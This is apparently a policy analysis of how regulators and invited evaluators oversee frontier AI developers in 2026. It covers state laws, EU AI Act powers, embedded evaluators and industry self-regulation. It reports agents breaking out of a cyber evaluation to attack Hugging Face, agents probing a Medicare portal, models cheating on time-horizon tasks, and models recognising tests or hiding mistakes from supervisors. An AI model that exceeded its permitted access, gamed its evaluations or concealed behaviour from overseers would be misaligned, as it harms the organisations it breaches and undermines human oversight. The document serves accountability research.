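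The Illinois auditor can see far more than the state. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, although it can restrict note-taking, forbid copies and require the auditor to work on its premises. The state receives a redacted report, and officials who ask for access to the report are entitled only to a redacted version. The audit must cover the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has followed the law, including its own framework. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible.

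Employees may be the best source of information about what a developer has left out. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a danger, but New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

### The EU's new powers

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that these powers escalate in steps. The Commission can start by requesting documents. Under the Commission's *Article 91*, a developer must hand over the records the Act requires it to keep and anything else needed to judge whether it complies.

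If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk without first finding the documents inadequate. The Commission can then require safeguards, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

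Fines in the European Union are much larger than in the American states. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. It could do so if the company broke the Act's safety rules, refused access, or gave incomplete or misleading information.

The European Commission can draw on more than what developers volunteer. A scientific panel can alert it to a risk or ask it to request information, and companies that build products on a model can file complaints. These sources may notice different problems than the developer does, though most of them will not have seen the developer's internal records.

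The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. Developers may be more candid in an informal discussion, and the regulator may learn what to ask for. But outsiders cannot judge how hard the officials pressed, and two House committees criticised this kind of close contact in the approval of Aduhelm.

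### The first binding requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The later date is probably when the news became public, because Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests that day.

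The Commission sent two sets of requests, which some press reports have treated as one. According to Mondaq, one set concerned security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues, so that figure is not a count of safety investigations.

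Article 91 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to supply the information the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. The requests were therefore mandatory, although their title, "Simple request for information", makes them sound optional. For some other AI systems, a company can ignore a simple request.

A request does not establish that a company broke the law, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. It also wants to rely less on replies. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise, the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. Having somewhere to test models will make its power to evaluate them more useful.

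### Changing the framework

A developer can usually rewrite the framework that a state holds it to. Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with published plans for future safeguards and regular reports on risk. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

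Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe if less careful competitors kept going. It also argued that a single company might be unable to meet the old policy's strictest safeguards without help from governments, and that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. These are serious arguments, and the second is especially hard for an outsider to dismiss. But a company could use the argument about competitors to justify dropping almost any expensive promise, and Anthropic benefits commercially from accepting it.

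Anthropic had published a separate document for complying with SB 53, so its rewrite did not necessarily weaken anything California could enforce. But SB 53 allows the same kind of change to a legally required framework. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The developer does not need the state's approval, and the state has no say over whether the justification is good.

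Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards when a model scores 60 on a test, and a new model scores 65. The developer would break the law if it ignored its own threshold. If it raised the threshold to 70 first, it could release the model without the extra safeguards and, on a plain reading of SB 53, explain the change up to 30 days later. Journalists and rivals might well notice, and the embarrassment could matter more to the developer than a $1 million fine.

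Forbidding developers to change their frameworks would also cause problems, because they sometimes have to replace outdated tests and would make fewer promises if they could never withdraw one. In the EU, however, the AI Act itself requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that weakens its framework still has that duty, and the Commission can require it to add safeguards.

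### What a summary can leave out

Even a truthful report can leave a regulator badly informed. The largest gap is about models used inside the company. In the three states, a developer must publish a report on a new model when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to someone outside. It can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing a report. It must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but how much it assesses depends largely on its own framework, and a developer that runs few tests will have little to summarise.

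European law may have a gap here too. According to a Huxiu commentary, the AI Act's duties apply only once a developer places a model on the EU market, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before then. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab48 reports. The Commission also expects developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which suggests that some duties begin before release. Both readings are plausible, and a court may have to decide between them.

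Regulators are also told little about earlier versions of a model. A developer may train many versions before release, but its summary normally covers only the last one. Suppose an early version hid its mistakes from its supervisors and the final version showed no sign of this. Further training may have removed the behaviour or taught the model to hide it better. A regulator that knows about the early result can ask which happened, but one that sees only a clean report on the final version has no reason to ask. The developer also decides, in its own framework, how large a change to a released model requires a new report.

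A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a single attempt will fail 95% of the time, but 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. Time, tools and expertise also matter, which may be why OpenAI's experts got stronger results from Astra than Irregular did. The state laws require developers to summarize their assessments, the results and the extent of outside involvement, but do not specifically require them to report the number of attempts, the time allowed or the tools used.

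Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because testers can do everything properly and still get the wrong answer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would then misbehave in only 2% of tests. A regulator that knew the recognition rate could divide that 2% by the 20% of tests the model didn't recognise and recover the true figure, provided the model treats unrecognised tests like real work. But testers usually estimate the recognition rate from the model's written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

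Embedded evaluators could get around this by checking records of ordinary use, which even a replay of past tasks like OpenAI's only simulates.

### One scoring choice and three results

Regulators also need to know how testers scored the results. METR, a non-profit outside evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. An intermediate treatment gave 71 hours.

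The same set of attempts can put a model's horizon above or below 50 hours, depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that would take a person 50 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time and its horizon is below 50 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and if the cheated attempts are left out, it is 57%. Both of those rates put the horizon above 50 hours.

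The right choice depends on how the figure will be used. An employer who wants to know how much honest work a model can do should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities may prefer the higher figure, because finding a way around a test can take considerable skill and a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. If a law required extra safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would depend on how cheating was scored.

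METR published the different results and did not consider them robust. It had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher figures should not be taken literally. A developer that ran the same test could truthfully report only 11.3 hours, and a regulator would not know that another defensible method gave a figure more than 20 times as high.

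### The Hugging Face attack

The dates of the July attack on Hugging Face show who knew what, and when.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Event | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation |
| 16 July | Disclosure by the victim | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
| 20 July | Discovery by the developer | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
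| Late August | Government inquiry | The AI Office sends its first formal requests to developers |
| 26 August | Full disclosure and outside review | OpenAI publishes a technical report; METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, publish theirs |
| Early September | Government inquiry | US Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were behind it. A stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay, because the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. If the period had started with OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, California's 15-day rule would have required a report by 4 August. The 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois would have required one by 23 July if those states' laws had been in force.

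It is doubtful that California's deadline applied. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways. Three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which the attack did not cause. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. A lawyer could argue either side. The test was meant to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply, but the agents would also have had to deceive OpenAI, and breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deception.

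OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Act's duty to report serious incidents was already in force in July, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking it. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so a cautious company has good reason to report even when it doubts that it has to.

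The full account came 37 days after OpenAI's discovery. Some of that delay was probably unavoidable, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. But a regulator deciding whether similar evaluations could safely continue would have needed at least a rough account much sooner.

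Outside review made OpenAI's account more credible, though the reviewers must have relied on the company for records of what its agents did. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office considered both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to the same report, legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents.

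Anthropic's part of that inquiry concerns its models' access to three outside organisations. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was slow to disclose what had happened. It did so on 30 July, though the evaluations involved went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Huxiu's commentary makes the more serious allegation that OpenAI staff noticed unusual communication between agents in tests in May and let training continue. This needs confirmation from the company's records before anyone relies on it. If it is true, OpenAI had a warning roughly two months before the attack, though staff may not have understood it. None of the three state laws clearly requires a developer to report a warning sign that has not yet led to harm.

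### Access to a Medicare portal

The timeline for the Medicare case is less precise. Bot Mutiny lists access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, among the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. It was probably one of the incidents covered in a September Associated Press report, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), which placed them in the summer. By 25 September, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites, and it paused training of its latest models within hours. If the access took place between June and August, at least three and a half weeks passed before the public heard of it.

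To judge that delay, a regulator would need the date when someone at OpenAI first knew. If staff found the access in September, the problem was monitoring, but if they found it in July, the company has to explain why it waited. An investigation or a government request to keep quiet could be a good explanation. The same delay could therefore call for better monitoring, a shorter deadline or no change. To find out which, an outside reviewer would have to check the company's logs and internal messages rather than rely on a press statement.

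The case also shows how much harm must occur before state AI laws require a report. An agent could enter a government system and read personal records without injuring anyone or causing $1 billion in damage. Its developer would not have to report this as a critical safety incident unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way SB 53 describes. Data breach laws might still require a notice, but probably to a different agency, which may not ask why the model behaved that way.

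Neither case is good evidence of concealment on its own. OpenAI seems not to have known at first that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and it later notified the EU and published a report alongside outside reviewers. It could have done less if it had wanted to hide the attack, although it could not have hidden it for long because the victim was already investigating. The public dates for the Medicare access fit both slow detection and deliberate delay.

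The evidence for capture is even weaker, because a company's delay in providing information is not a policymaker's decision. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident is a more plausible example of capture. Trade groups asked California for narrower definitions, and legislators limited the duty to report stolen model weights. But showing capture would still require evidence that lobbying is why a case like the Medicare access falls outside the law, and that the public would have been safer if officials had received many more reports of incidents in which nobody was hurt.

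## Outside evaluators and industry self-regulation in 2026

None of the three state laws gives officials an express right to test a model, so in 2026 American developers faced their closest scrutiny from outsiders they had invited. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow the advance of AI models. As a first step, he proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment.

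Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested models through an external interface before release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published later that month, argues that many risks depend on how a developer uses and controls its models internally, and that such tests can't show this. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

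How much outsiders learn from an embedded evaluator depends on who chooses it, who pays, what it may see, who controls publication and who can end its access.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

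The exclusion of model architecture could matter because evaluators learn a lot from the reasoning that current models write out. That evidence would be less useful if a new architecture let models do more of their reasoning invisibly. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. It generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, but only after internal approval.

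METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

Developers had more control earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the company had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary.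 METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

The terms varied even within one company. That same summer, METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR was free to state on the front page of its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The evaluators of the monitoring system were not free to make a similar statement, which would have helped readers judge how far to trust the rest of their report.

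The October terms came out of a negotiation. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR also published its own demands the day before the announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

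Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the highest tier and has more freedom than the others. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access than METR but can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

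A favourable review from the lowest tier is weak evidence, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. To weigh it, readers would need to know how many reviews Anthropic commissioned and how many it allowed evaluators to publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations, each with a specific task:

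- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.
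- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than auditing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares it to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that a developer might buy has a conflict of interest, although Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence.

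Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. Transluce's staff would have six weeks from early December to examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe, but they have to ask OpenAI for anything else.

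Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. That covers much more than the categories in the METR agreement, since almost everything Transluce sees will be non-public. Transluce's agreement also forbids it to publish results on internal-only models. Outsiders know least about internal deployment, so the ban keeps some of the most useful information the pilot could produce out of public view.

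The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to this committee. That gives OpenAI's directors an independent source of information about the company's staff, which could improve their decisions. A government official would still see only the public version unless OpenAI or the committee shared the full report.

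Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". These lists solve part of the problem Dye identified, that outsiders cannot tell a company hiding a result from one that has none. If OpenAI refuses to provide logs, readers will at least know that the logs exist. But readers may not be suspicious enough of the refusal, since many of the volunteers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were too trusting when information was withheld.

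### Conversations that need approval

The strictest limits are on access to OpenAI's employees. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before they talk substantively. Apollo can suggest more people to interview.

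Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish what it found. If the logs for that weekend were outside the agreed scope, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

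The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator should check rumours before publishing them. But an employee who has to speak with the company's knowledge will probably say less. Some of Boeing's authorized representatives feared the consequences of reporting that they were being pressured, even though they had an official role in safety checks.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These would show when staff first noticed a problem and how seriously they took it, which outsiders did not know about the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. The messages may also contain private matters and trade secrets, so a developer could reasonably limit an evaluator to searches on agreed subjects.

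### Whether OpenAI met Altman's pledge

Altman pledged that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the November agreements do not provide it. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

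METR may have the most freedom of the four. It decides what to investigate first and designs its own experiments, but only within the training run that OpenAI chose. It does not have the general access to OpenAI's work that it has to Anthropic's.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, which is a fair defence of starting small. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader one in early 2027 but have not settled the details. The public should be able to tell by mid-2027 whether OpenAI was working toward its pledge or replacing it with something weaker.

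Critics suspect the second. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. But he points out that OpenAI's post presents the programme as part of its commitments under an agreement with the White House and does not mention Altman's promise. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* reports Tomek Korbak's objection that the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, had been the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack.

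### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its agreement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Banks and AI developers both know more about their own risks than any outsider does. But METR works under an agreement with Anthropic and lacks the legal authority of a bank examiner.

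| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Examiners at a large American bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person | The regulator |
| Who pays? | Anthropic requires financial independence, but provides hardware and office space | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Mostly the banks, through compulsory charges |
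| What may it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, with a few exclusions | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Whatever the regulator asks for |
| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly | Transluce, subject to broader redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models | The regulator, which normally keeps the findings confidential |
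| Who can end the access? | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | It ends after six weeks, and OpenAI decides on any extra access | The regulator |

Unlike a bank examiner, METR can tell the public what it finds. But a bank regulator can order a bank to fix a problem, while METR can only publish and hope that customers, journalists or legislators respond. The right to publish therefore matters more in AI than in banking, and a developer that restricts it removes most of the evaluator's influence.

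A court can also compel a developer to hand over records that an invited evaluator never sees. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, lawyers for the state could demand internal messages and question employees under oath. But a lawsuit is slow and usually starts after the harm, so it is a poor substitute for someone who can notice a problem during training.

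### Whether an invited evaluator is independent

The experts Reuters cites are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A developer can benefit from this choice even if every evaluator reports honestly. If ten competent organisations would judge a borderline safety case differently, the developer can invite the three that are usually the most lenient. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.

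METR's record suggests that evaluators don't automatically lose access when they criticize a developer. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a section on the dangers of AI systems that automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to the review, Anthropic's survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic later gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator. OpenAI also chose METR again after the review of OpenAI's monitoring system found flaws.

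In March, METR (2026) also read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and publicly assessed the redactions, so its right to challenge redactions predates the October agreement.

These cases count against the simplest version of the objection, but they cannot settle it. Nobody outside the companies knows which organisations the companies considered and rejected. An evaluator may also soften a judgment unasked to protect its next contract, and readers of the published report could not tell. This risk should grow as losing embedded access becomes a bigger setback to an evaluator's research. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, whatever the evaluator published, would reduce the risk.

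METR is under less financial pressure than the Gujarat auditors were. It announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need a developer's fees to survive. Anthropic requires that its evaluators own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. However, developers have subsidised evaluators in other ways. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, acknowledges that companies had given METR computing credits and non-public access. Donations can also create a conflict of interest if donors own shares in a developer or have strong views about what the evaluator should find.

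Social ties are harder to remove than financial ones. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and people in this small field often know each other from previous jobs. Evaluators may therefore share a developer's assumptions about which risks matter, a form of Kwak's cultural capture. Barring evaluators from hiring developers' former employees would reduce the problem but also exclude many of the people who understand how a frontier model works. The conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's programme are a compromise.

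Developers, in turn, fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor. Anthropic therefore keeps METR's embedded team separate even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. But separating the embedded team also means that fewer colleagues can check its judgment.

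The team's size is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents.

Whether he is right depends on what the evaluators are looking for. Suppose a developer has 10,000 relevant records and the evaluators read 300 of them, chosen at random. They have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that affects 1% of the records, but only a 3% chance of seeing a serious event that appears in a single record. A small team can therefore check whether a developer's general account of its models is accurate, but it needs tips from employees to find rare events. It also has to choose the records itself, which makes OpenAI's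 limits on scope and conversations more harmful than they look.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. The danger would be greatest if a legislature or court accepted a narrow, lenient assessment as proof that a developer had taken care, because the developer's choice of evaluator would then influence its legal obligations.

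### The White House Accord

The agreement OpenAI's post cites is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Leaders of other technology companies, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

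The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it at length. On 3 December, after members of its AI task force met the companies, the White House announced deadlines. The dates below come from the White House statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

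| Layer | What the company promised in September | Deadline announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
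| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the outsiders | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The layers are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. If a monitor misses an agent leaving its test environment, the internal team should find the failure, or the external auditor should if the team does not. The board committee can then make the company act. This works only if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose the monitor, team and auditor each miss a particular problem 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the team and auditor both rely on the monitor's logs, a problem missing from the logs will get past all three, and the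 figure could be close to 20%.

The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also points out that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Each company chooses its own auditor, who checks whether the company's controls work "as intended". The company decides what it intended, so a developer with modest controls could pass if they work reliably.

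Even so, the Accord extends outside review to companies that had promised much less. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to embedded evaluators, whereas Google, Meta and xAI now have a public deadline for hiring an outside auditor. If one of them misses it, journalists and competitors can say so. The deadlines are short, with less than a month between the meeting and 31 December, which favours evaluators who already work with a developer over a new and possibly more independent firm.

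The Accord may have had the opposite effect on OpenAI, by making it easier to abandon a more demanding informal commitment. Altman had promised employee-like access 17 days before the signing. The Accord calls only for independent assessments, which the November pilots can plausibly provide, and OpenAI now uses the Accord to explain the pilots.

The signatories also acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Developers' safety frameworks entered California law by a similar route. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. If Congress later adopts these, companies with an interest in the outcome will have written the first draft, and legislators will need independent advice on what it leaves out.

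### A standards body run by developers

Three of the signatories had already planned an organisation that could write such standards. The Information reported on 24 September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intended to set up a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) relays the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* for The Next Web, which had not verified it. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to later reports, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. As of late September, nobody had explained how it would enforce those standards.

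The body would be a self-regulatory organization, which an industry runs to set and enforce rules for its members. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is private and funded by the industry, but the law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. It can also demand documents and testimony, and a person who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

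A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA. FINRA has to submit its rules to the SEC, which can reject or change them. The SEC also inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties, and a firm that loses its appeal can go to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

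Without the SEC, developers could refuse to join the self-regulatory body, or leave when a rule became expensive, so it could sustain only rules that its least willing important member accepted. If the founders agreed on weak tests, no official could reject them. A small company that failed to get its auditor certified would have no public agency to appeal to, though it might sue under competition law. That law is also a problem for the founders, because agreements between rivals on when to release products invite suspicion even if their purpose is safety.

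According to Stan, the developers first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Their initial preference counts against the idea that they simply wanted the weakest arrangement. But a federal body might also have given them a substitute for state rules, and OpenAI had already asked California to accept such a substitute.

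On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a version of the federal plan in which a standards body modeled on FINRA would review frontier models up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later required to deploy a model in the United States.

That last step would change which kind of capture is more likely. While membership is optional, the main danger is weak standards, because the body has to keep its members. Once the body controls access to the American market, Stigler's concern about barriers to entry becomes more relevant. Established developers could then favour tests that suit their own methods or take months to prepare for, and a newcomer would have to pass them before earning anything.

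### Who should pay for the standards

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, examines the FINRA model in more detail. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi is a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The three regard a FINRA-inspired body that reports to the SEC as a reasonable answer to a real problem, provided its founders make the right choices at the start.

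Their first concern is that companies fund their own evaluators, which they compare to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board. This helps, but public governors may acquire conflicts of interest, and the board's priorities can drift even while they keep their majority.

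Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would therefore keep three functions financially and organisationally separate: defining what counts as safe, building testing tools, and carrying out evaluations. The work of defining safety should receive no money from AI companies. Companies could instead fund testing tools for all evaluators to share, through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons.

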